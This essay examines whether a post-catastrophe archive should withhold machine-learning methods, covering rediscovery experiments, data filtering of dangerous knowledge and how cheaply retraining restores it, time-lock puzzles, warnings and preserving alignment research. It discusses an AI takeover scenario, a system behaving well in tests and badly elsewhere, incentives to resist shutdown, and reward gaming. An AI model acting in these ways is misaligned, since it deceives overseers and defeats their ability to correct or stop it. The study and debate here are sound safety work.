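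*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses evidence from later studies that models can also describe the behaviour they are learning, and that they come to trust sources that have proved reliable. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data in practical settings.

Rediscovering a method is harder than naming a city. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained three models to stop recalling 20 famous algorithms, one at a time, then set programming problems that needed the missing algorithm. The models could run code and try again after a failure, but without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model.

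Even the models without hints had some help, because each problem stated how efficient the solution had to be. This implied that a fast method existed, much as the young physicists knew that bombs worked. That clue was often enough for simple algorithms. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms that a programming website rates as easier, but none recovered any of the six it rates as hardest.

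Real hints raised the best model's average success rate from 35% to 41% when they described the approach in general terms, and to 73% when they gave step-by-step guidance. One model never found the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a way of calculating shortest routes, until it received the general hint, and then it succeeded 84% of the time. The same kind of hint did not help with Strassen's algorithm, an unexpected shortcut for multiplying grids of numbers. A two-page account of neural networks in an archive might therefore make some searches almost unnecessary and leave others as hard as before.

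Retrying with feedback helped less. When a second copy of one model explained why each attempt had failed, the model's success rate rose from about 21% to 30%, but it still recovered only the same half of the algorithms, though more reliably.

These models had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, so larger ones might do much better. They may also have kept traces of what they were supposed to forget, and a modern model that appears to rediscover something may be remembering it. In a small experiment, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a 20-billion-parameter model to choose the real scientific reinterpretation from two candidates in five cases. It was right 87% of the time with the names shown and 48% with them hidden, which is no better than guessing.

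### Models that stop at a date

Vintage language models avoid much of this problem because their makers train them only on text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It was the largest vintage model when it appeared.

Levine and colleagues tested whether models like talkie, with no knowledge of digital computers, could learn to program. They showed each model some short Python functions and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved some of the problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For example, when given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, talkie produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

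Models of the same design trained on the modern web did far better. The vintage models improved with size, but slowly. Their makers also want to know whether such a model could arrive at inventions made after its cutoff date, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Testing this would come much closer to answering the archivist's question, but in April 2026 it was still only a goal.

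Another project has tried to lead a model from nineteenth-century physics to modern physics. Its developer trained GPT-1900, with 3.3 billion parameters, on 22 billion tokens from before 1900 and then on more physics texts. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that also practised on observations the old physics could not explain, such as radioactive decay and light knocking electrons out of metal, and earned rewards for reasoning about why its theories failed. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics test, and a later one did better.

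The exercise gives the model a lot of help. Its developer knew which observations would overturn the old physics and showed them to the model one at a time. Physicists in 1900 had to pick them out from many other puzzles, most of which led nowhere. An archive could accidentally give survivors similar help if it included a history of computing that described the problems but left out the solutions.

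Vintage models also show how a modern idea can be misunderstood without the right background. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) reports that a model trained on Victorian texts described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that a model trained on Classical Chinese explained artificial intelligence in perfect grammar, using Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma. Survivors who found the words "neural network" in an old newspaper might do little better at first, but unlike these models, they could compare the newspaper with other sources and try things out.

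### How much filtering removes

Companies that release open-weight models have a problem like the archivist's, because they cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it. Some now remove dangerous subjects from the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from a set of training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of all documents. The models did no better than chance on one set of questions about the subject, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge.

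That last result is encouraging for withholding, since it suggests that general learning does not automatically fill a specific gap. But the filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so they could still use the facts they lacked. A well-educated survivor who found the withheld information could probably do the same.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that removing medical material from training data token by token was more effective than dropping whole documents. With token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Token filtering slightly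 weakened the model's knowledge of biology, but the researchers saw no damage to its knowledge of subjects further from medicine.

A filtered model can quickly regain a missing ability when somebody supplies the missing text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a filtered model with about a billion parameters on medical papers. After 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words (a fairly short book), it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A model whose original training had also actively suppressed medical knowledge needed about 20 times as much text.

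O'Brien and colleagues found much greater resistance, with their models withstanding 305 million tokens of retraining, equivalent to reading about 1,100 books twice. Part of the difference is probably due to what the two studies measured. The other study measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which it can learn partly by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions.

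Even the more resistant gap is cheap to close. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such retraining run would cost less than $100 in computing. In their experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins, and restoring the largest model's lost ability cost about $80 at most. Both figures assume that somebody still has the missing data, so they are better evidence of the danger from one surviving copy than of what survivors could do without one.

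Maiwald and colleagues also found that their larger filtered models were better than smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, although the training data contained no such proteins. This improvement with size was about 36% as large as in the unfiltered models. Knowledge of other proteins evidently carried over in part.

Machine learning may be easier to reconstruct than the facts in these experiments. Nobody could work out from general reading which mutations occurred in a particular virus. But the core of machine learning mostly recombines mathematics that survivors would keep, so it is more like the algorithms that Zhao and colleagues removed, some of which were easily recovered.

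### What the leaks reveal about editing

Vintage models also test how well an editor can remove everything about a subject, because their makers have to remove every trace of events after the model's cutoff date. Talkie's makers filtered its training data with software that looked for anachronisms, but versions of the model could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, which date from 1933 onwards. The 13-billion-parameter version also gave some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

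Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, had similar trouble with TypewriterLM, a model that is meant to know of nothing after 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices, but still say that eliminating leaks completely "remains challenging". They traced the model's knowledge of two later events, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to misdated texts. Catalogues sometimes list every volume of a journal under the year the journal began, so a volume from the 1960s could be dated to the nineteenth century.

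The leaks were small when Luo and colleagues tested several vintage models on 1,744 historical events. By their more generous standard, the conversational version of talkie showed knowledge of about 53% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. But a leak of that size matters more for a four-page method than for a century of history, because survivors need to find the method only once.

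A language model can learn something from very small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Better filters need accurate labels for what to remove, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes getting those labels at scale as a critical challenge.

Withholding is more realistic for a small printed library than for a digital archive, which would also hold most of the technical detail. Ten people who each checked one book a day would get through 3,000 books in 300 days, and they would understand what they read. Nobody could check Wikipedia or a snapshot of the web that way, so the editor would have to rely on software like that used for the vintage models.

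### Knowledge that took centuries to return

Rediscovery has sometimes taken a very long time. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device from around the second or first century BC, used at least 30 bronze gears to predict the positions of the Sun and Moon. Simpler geared calendars survive from Byzantium and the Islamic world, so the craft did not vanish completely. But the next known devices of comparable complexity are the astronomical clocks of fourteenth-century Europe, some 1,400 years later.

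People lost the cure for scurvy while civilization was flourishing. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to all its sailors in the 1790s, and the disease almost vanished from its ships. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Hardly anyone noticed the difference, because steamships had made voyages too short for scurvy to develop. When polar explorers got scurvy despite drinking the juice, many doctors decided it had never worked and blamed tainted meat.

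The navy kept its records throughout, so documents alone did not preserve the knowledge. People also had to understand why the cure worked. Medicine began to recover the lost knowledge in 1907, partly by luck, when two Norwegian researchers studying a different disease used guinea pigs, which are among the few animals that can get scurvy.

Small populations may be especially likely to lose skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and its few thousand inhabitants later gave up bone tools and stopped eating fish with scales. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that a group this small has too few skilled people to copy from, so complicated techniques slowly decay. Other researchers think the Tasmanians made these changes because they had better sources of food. If Henrich is right, this loss of skills would be greatest among survivors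 in the first centuries after a collapse, long before anyone could build a computer.

### Technologies that people left alone

People can also know about a technology for centuries without developing it. Hero of Alexandria described a ball that spun on jets of steam in the first century AD. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine of the modern kind in 1712, when British mines needed pumping and had cheap coal. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico made small animal figures with wheels, but nobody there used carts, probably because they had no horses or oxen to pull them.

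Political choices can also hold a technology back. Japanese armies used guns in huge numbers in the late sixteenth century. After the wars ended, the Tokugawa government restricted gunmaking, and the country's firearms changed little for two centuries. Historians disagree about how far Japan gave up guns, since many villages kept them to scare animals. The policy depended on peace at home and few threats from abroad, and it collapsed after American warships arrived in 1853.

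Human reproductive cloning is a more recent example. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and have since cloned monkeys, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. The knowledge is public, but laws, professional disapproval and weak demand have held people back.

AI researchers once largely neglected neural networks. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simple learning network, the perceptron, in 1958. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on what such networks could not do, and for more than a decade most researchers and funders preferred other approaches. A few people kept working on them, and interest in neural networks returned in the 1980s.

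Advanced AI probably lacks the features that kept technologies such as Hero's steam ball idle for so long. Small neural networks can be profitable almost at once, and by the late 1990s they were reading a substantial share of American cheques. A successful small network also gives its owners a reason to try a larger one. The longest delays also come from societies with very few researchers, whereas a society able to manufacture fast chips would have many thousands of engineers, some of whom would be curious about brains.

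### Whether rediscovery would come before fast chips

Survivors have a large advantage over the models in these experiments because they have generations to search and can test their ideas in the real world. But they need enough wealth to support researchers who may find nothing.

In the earlier timeline, programmable computers arrive in year 100 and fast enough chips in year 150. If, for example, the survivors' researchers make the necessary discovery once every 25 years on average, the chance that nobody has made it after t years of computing is e^(−t/25), or about 14% by year 150. A society with a tenth as many researchers would have an 82% chance of still lacking the method after the same 50 years.

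But the poorer society would also need longer to develop fast chips. If that took ten times as long, the chance of still lacking the method when the chips arrived would be 14% again. Poverty therefore delays advanced AI without making the withheld chapter more important. Withholding has an effect only if people develop chips faster than learning methods, which could happen if they had many uses for computers but little interest in machines that learn.

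The result also depends on how many separate insights the method needs. If survivors had to make three discoveries in turn, each taking 25 years on average, the chance of still lacking at least one of them in year 150 would be

e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2),

or about 68%. The true number of insights is hard to settle, because each can look obvious afterwards. The teaching program's four pages contain several, but survivors could replace some of them with more computing.

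These chances apply only if every copy has gone. In the earlier example, with 20 archivists under a shared rule and an even chance that all other copies disappear, the gap remained about 28% of the time. After allowing for rediscovery, the chance that withholding causes any delay falls to between 4% and 19%, or between 1% and 4% without the shared rule. Only the upper part of the 4% to 19% range exceeds the minimum of about 9% needed to justify withholding when survivors suffered the full harm from the missing material.

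## Alternatives to withholding: staged access, warnings and safety research

Withholding would seldom delay advanced AI, and survivors would go without the material either way. An archivist who accepts this could include the knowledge and try to control when readers can access it, warn them about its dangers, or add research on making AI safe.

### A ladder without locks

Staged access means arranging an archive so that readers reach some contents only after rebuilding certain abilities. The Lifeboat Foundation's InfoPreserver is the closest existing project to this. Its editors sort documents into six levels and put each one at the lowest level where it becomes useful. A0 covers the first days and weeks of survival, with water, fire, shelter and first aid. A1 is for settled communities, A2 for the beginnings of industry, and A3 for regional systems such as dams, ports and hospitals. Computing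 first appears at A4, with electrical engineering and advanced medicine. AI is at A5, the frontier, in a folder next to biotechnology and space technology.

A5 also has folders for ethics boards, risk reviewers and technology governance councils, and one for notes on failure and regression. Keeping these near the AI material is sensible, but by the project's own rule some of them belong at lower levels. A society needs to think about governing AI at A4, while its computers are still slow. Instructions for recognising a data centre that took part in the catastrophe would be useful at A0.

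The editors are more careful with military material than with AI, which has no quarantine. Military material has its own section with a quarantine folder for sources, and the introductory files include a "firewall" for defence content. The quarantine is evidently not a ban, since A4 has folders for advanced weapons and electronic warfare.

The levels are only labels, and any reader can ignore them. InfoPreserver plans for many independent sites, each with a complete copy, and requires every document to be a printable PDF that people can use without electricity. The labels would help a hungry community decide which folder to open first, but they wouldn't stop an ambitious government from starting with A5.

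Printing costs may unintentionally limit access to the AI material. The project wants the collection to fit in about a terabyte, or about 50,000 documents if files average 20 megabytes. Few sites could print that many, and the project expects some to print only the most important parts. Those sites would presumably start with A0, leaving most of the AI material on disks that fail within decades.

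### Barriers that readers cannot skip

A physical barrier would be harder to ignore. The Arch Mission Foundation's nickel libraries can already be read only with a microscope. But Antonie van Leeuwenhoek was making lenses that magnified more than 200 times in the 1670s, some 270 years before the first electronic computers, and survivors who followed Dartnell's advice would have a microscope early on. Text this small would therefore keep out only readers who were still centuries away from building AI.

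Archives can raise the barrier by making text smaller. In 1985 Tom Newman, a Stanford student, used an electron beam to write a passage from *A Tale of Two Cities* at 1/25,000 of its normal size, so small that it can be read only with an electron microscope. The first electron microscopes date from the early 1930s, about a decade before electronic computers. Data that needs a computer to decode, like most of the film in Svalbard, therefore sets a slightly higher barrier.

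However, a higher barrier is not necessarily safer. Survivors with slow computers can use the old methods to study weak AI, so the worst time to find a chapter on machine learning is after fast chips have arrived. An archivist should therefore want a barrier that people can pass as soon as their first computers run, and coded data comes close to that. Its benefit over plain print would be modest, because it would only keep the archive from telling people about AI before they could build it, which would give them one less reason to race towards computers.

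### Time-lock puzzles

Cryptographers have looked for a way to lock information for a chosen number of years. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) proposed encrypting a message so that the reader must complete a long chain of calculations before decrypting it. Each calculation needs the result of the one before, so using more computers does not make the work faster.

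To make the puzzle, the sender multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. The reader starts with a number a, squares it, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then does the same to the remainder, t times in all. The result is

b = a^(2ᵗ) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Subtracting b from a published number reveals the key to the message. The sender doesn't have to do all this work. Anyone who knows p and q can find the remainder e when 2ᵗ is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), and then calculate b = aᵉ mod n directly.

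For example, if p = 7 and q = 11, then n = 77. With a = 2 and t = 10, the reader squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle the primes are hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to recover them from n.

The sender can fix the number of steps exactly but has to guess how fast the reader's computer will be. In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings, meant to keep a time capsule at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) closed for 35 years. Rivest's *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* says he started from an estimated 3,000 squarings a second and assumed that computers would become 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster after that.

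MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle that served as the lock after three and a half years of computing on an ordinary PC processor. A second team used specially programmed hardware and needed about two months. These times imply roughly 720,000 squarings a second for Fabrot and 15 million for the team. An early computer doing one squaring a second would take 2.5 million years.

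Rivest then set a harder puzzle. In his talk, he gives the target solving time as 50 years, while MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) says only that it should take at least 15. If the puzzle's designers are this unsure about computers a few decades ahead, an archivist has little hope of predicting the computers of a civilization that doesn't exist yet.

The delay also counts down only while a computer is working on the puzzle, so time spent in a vault doesn't count. Rivest and colleagues thought such puzzles might suit delays of less than a month. For AI, they would also favor the wrong readers. They would shut out survivors with slow computers, who could study weak AI in relative safety, but give survivors with fast computers the AI methods almost at once.

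The same paper suggests leaving secrets with trusted agents who reveal them on an agreed date. Few agents would do this after a collapse, but the paper also uses secret sharing, which could work without them. The sender splits a key into shares so that any reader with enough of them can rebuild it. If two shares are enough, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share can be another point on the line. A reader needs two points to work out the line and find the key, and learns nothing about the key from one alone.

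An archivist could split the material into five shares, store them on five continents, and require any three to recover it. Readers would then need long-distance travel and probably some cooperation, which is a better test of readiness for AI than owning a microscope. But an empire could collect the shares by force. And if each share had an even chance of surviving, there would be a 50% chance of losing the material for good.

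### Warning or silence

Withholding knowledge can also tempt people to look for it. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an attention hazard as the risk created by drawing attention to a powerful idea, even one that people already know. Someone looking for a powerful technology has to search among many possibilities, and a warning can narrow the search. A clumsy attempt to hide the idea can do the same. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a former British spy's rather dull memoir, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

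In the earlier example with ten equally promising approaches, knowing that one of them worked raised the first attempt's chance of success from 2% to 10%. A warning that mentioned neural networks could raise it to nearly 100%.

Experts on nuclear waste have argued over a similar problem since the early 1980s. A United States task force concluded in 1984 that a warning could last 10,000 years only with the help of monumental structures, disturbing enough that people would keep passing on stories about them, according to National Geographic's *How do we warn future generations to avoid our buried nuclear waste?*

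Experts advising on the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico for waste from nuclear weapons production, disagreed about whether to warn future people about the site or stay silent. Trauth, Hora and Guzowski (1993), in *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion*, describe how four groups of experts first imagined the societies that might live there over the next 10,000 years. Two of the groups advised against marking the site because markers would attract the curious. Team B, one of two teams that then designed markers, replied that companies were already mining and extracting oil in the area, so somebody might drill into the waste by accident.

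Finland offers a better case for silence. *This 1.9 billion-year-old bedrock will soon house the world's 1st permanent nuclear* (PBS News, 2026) describes Onkalo, a repository for spent nuclear fuel. *The nuclear waste repository in Finland designed to outlast modern civilisation* (Bass and Kwan, 2026) reported in November that Onkalo was about to begin operations. The waste will lie more than 400 metres down in ancient rock, and the builders plan to leave no markers on the surface. Future people would have little reason to dig there.

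AI is more like the New Mexico case, because survivors would want fast computers for other purposes and could come across learning methods without any warning. Most nuclear waste experts have also moved away from silence about repositories. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory Across Generations* (2019) aims to ensure that society does not forget them. Hotzel (2019) lists nine approaches that the agency's project recommends combining, including archives, markers, time capsules and education. He has also said that prescribed forgetting does not work.

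But the comparison with nuclear waste has a serious weakness. The New Mexico planners were trying to prevent accidents, and they assumed that people who understood what was underground would leave it alone. Buried waste is worth little to anyone who understands it, whereas advanced AI could bring wealth and military power. A warning about AI might make its readers more careful, but some of them would also want to build it.

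### How much to tell

Trauth and colleagues report two rules from Team B that would suit an archive. The first is to tell the truth, since people who discover one falsehood may stop believing the rest. The second is to mark only the ground above the waste. If the markers covered a much larger area, somebody would eventually dig inside it, find nothing and conclude that the warning was false. A warning against all computing would lose credibility in the same way once someone built a harmless calculator.

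Both teams graded their messages by complexity, using a four-level scheme by David Givens, an anthropologist on Team B. The table adapts this scheme to AI.

| Level | Message at a waste site | Equivalent for AI | What a would-be builder learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | People made this | An earlier civilization built thinking machines | AI is possible |
| 2 | It is dangerous | The machines helped to destroy that civilization | AI is powerful |
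| 3 | What, why, when, where, who and how | What people built, what they overlooked and how it ended | Which general approach worked |
| 4 | Detailed records and diagrams | Research papers and code | How to do it |

Stopping at either of the first two levels may be the worst option, because readers would learn that AI is possible and powerful but not how to avoid the disaster. An account at the third level would give them something to act on. It should describe what the system could do, how much computing went into it, what people had allowed it to control and which warning signs they missed. If the system had behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere, for example, survivors would know not to rely on tests that a system could recognise. The account should also explain what stopped the system, and whether that was planned or luck.

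The amount of computing would be especially useful because survivors could measure their own machines against it without knowing the old methods. But the figure would soon become inaccurate once they developed their own methods. If those methods improved threefold a year, as methods did the first time, a limit that was right at the start would be about 240 times too high after five years.

Only survivors of the catastrophe could write this account, and many of them would have little time for it because they would be looking for food. An archive could help by including a list of questions to answer, blank metal plates and an engraving tool. Team A, which designed the other set of markers for New Mexico, similarly wanted space on the stones for later people to add their own language.

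Nuclear waste organisations are also working on a short document called a key information file. *Long-term marking or*, from the Swiss nuclear waste disposal organisation Nagra, says that outside bodies are reviewing a Swedish draft. A summary like this would probably reach more readers than a complete technical record, and it would reveal less about how to build AI.

Even a clear warning may not change what people do. In the Japanese village of Aneyoshi, a stone put up after a 1933 tsunami warns people not to build below it. The villagers obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of their houses. Other towns on the same coast had old warning stones, but people built on the low ground anyway. *The semiotic design of deep geological nuclear repositories* (2022) distinguishes between communicating a warning and transmitting a memory. Aneyoshi seems to have had both, since the villagers also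 remembered earlier waves that killed nearly everyone there.

### Keeping alignment research and the people who do it

Some people want to leave survivors the beginnings of a solution as well as a warning about the problem. The 2022 forum post *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* proposes "alignment backup kits" and small grants for people around the world who agree to store them safely. A basic kit would hold existing research, and an advanced one would let its owners add new work for a long time after the collapse. The contents would come from a collection of alignment research that volunteers were already assembling to train language models.

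The post suggests storing the research in several ways, including on paper, in the Arctic World Archive and on quartz glass. The machines that write to quartz glass are not for sale, so survivors could not add to it. Compact discs are convenient but would probably decay before a badly damaged society could read them again. DOTS, a durable tape, can hold either readable pages or digital files, though the author was not sure whether it was for sale.

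Readers added stainless steel and etched glass to the list. One pointed out that a millimetre of corrosion hardly weakens a steel beam two centimetres thick, but would erase letters a tenth of a millimetre deep.

The second half of the plan is to keep the researchers working. Supporters would buy land where farming or fishing could produce a surplus, settle some people there in advance, and draw up a list of researchers to bring in when danger threatened. If nine out of ten people had to produce food and other necessities, 20 researchers would need a community of 200. They would also have to train successors. If each generation had an 80% chance of passing the work on, the research would have only a one-in-three chance of surviving five handovers, or about 125 years.

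One commenter thought saving experts was perhaps as important as saving papers, because newcomers could not easily learn experts' intuitions from documents. Another worried about appearances, since films often show a privileged few escaping to an ark while everyone else dies. The author hoped most people would see the difference between the rich saving themselves and researchers continuing work meant to protect everybody.

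In the most troubling exchange, a commenter suggested that a nuclear war or pandemic that halted economic progress for decades might be one of the few ways for humanity to survive AI, because alignment research needs less money than AI development. Another asked why people shouldn't worry that the first would try to cause such a catastrophe. The proposed archive would not give anyone the means to do so, but it could make a collapse seem less harmful to someone who already thought this way. Its supporters would be wise to present it as insurance and avoid describing a collapse as an opportunity.

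MacAskill wants people to print the main findings of alignment research, along with general science, on paper, microfilm or etched metal and store them in durable repositories in several places. He thinks this could cost very little and might do a lot of good for the money. At five cents a page, printing a thousand copies of a hundred 30-page papers would cost $150,000. He thinks repositories could shorten and soften the danger of a second run, but would not remove it.

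Only one copy has to survive. If 100 copies each had an independent 3% chance of reaching a reader, at least one would do so about 95% of the time.

The value of that copy is less certain. In MacAskill's main case, people have aligned their AI before the collapse, so the archive could contain a solution that worked. After a failed AI takeover, it would contain research that had not prevented the disaster. Survivors could still learn which problems were hard and which ideas people had tried. But they might also trust a technique that had contributed to the catastrophe, unless somebody had added a note about what happened.

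### Whether the research would still make sense

Some alignment research needs no machine learning. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid a reward for every rat's tail, so people cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed. The story shows why it is dangerous to reward a measure of success instead of success itself, which is also a central problem in training AI. It is just as easy to explain why a capable system could be hard to switch off. If the system expects to gain U by finishing its task and nothing if someone turns it off, it has a reason to resist whenever resisting would reduce that gain by less than U.

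Practical techniques are harder to separate from the methods they are meant to make safe. One common technique asks people which of two answers they prefer and gives each answer a score r, so that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

This is the same medical statisticians' formula. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. Anybody who understood this explanation would also know how to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Research on detecting signs of deception inside neural networks reveals even more, because readers can't understand it without knowing how the networks work.

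Even safety research that survivors understood might not apply to the AI they built. The story of the rats would apply to any system that learns from rewards, and the argument about switching off would apply to any system that pursues a goal. But a map of the inside of a transformer would be of little use to people whose AI worked in some other way, and survivors would be more likely to build such an AI if they had to find their own methods.

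Including machine learning in the archive would make the old safety research more useful, because survivors who followed the old methods would build systems like those the researchers had studied. But they would probably also build them sooner. Whether the benefit outweighs that drawback depends on how safe the old design could be made, which is another reason for survivors to record what went wrong.
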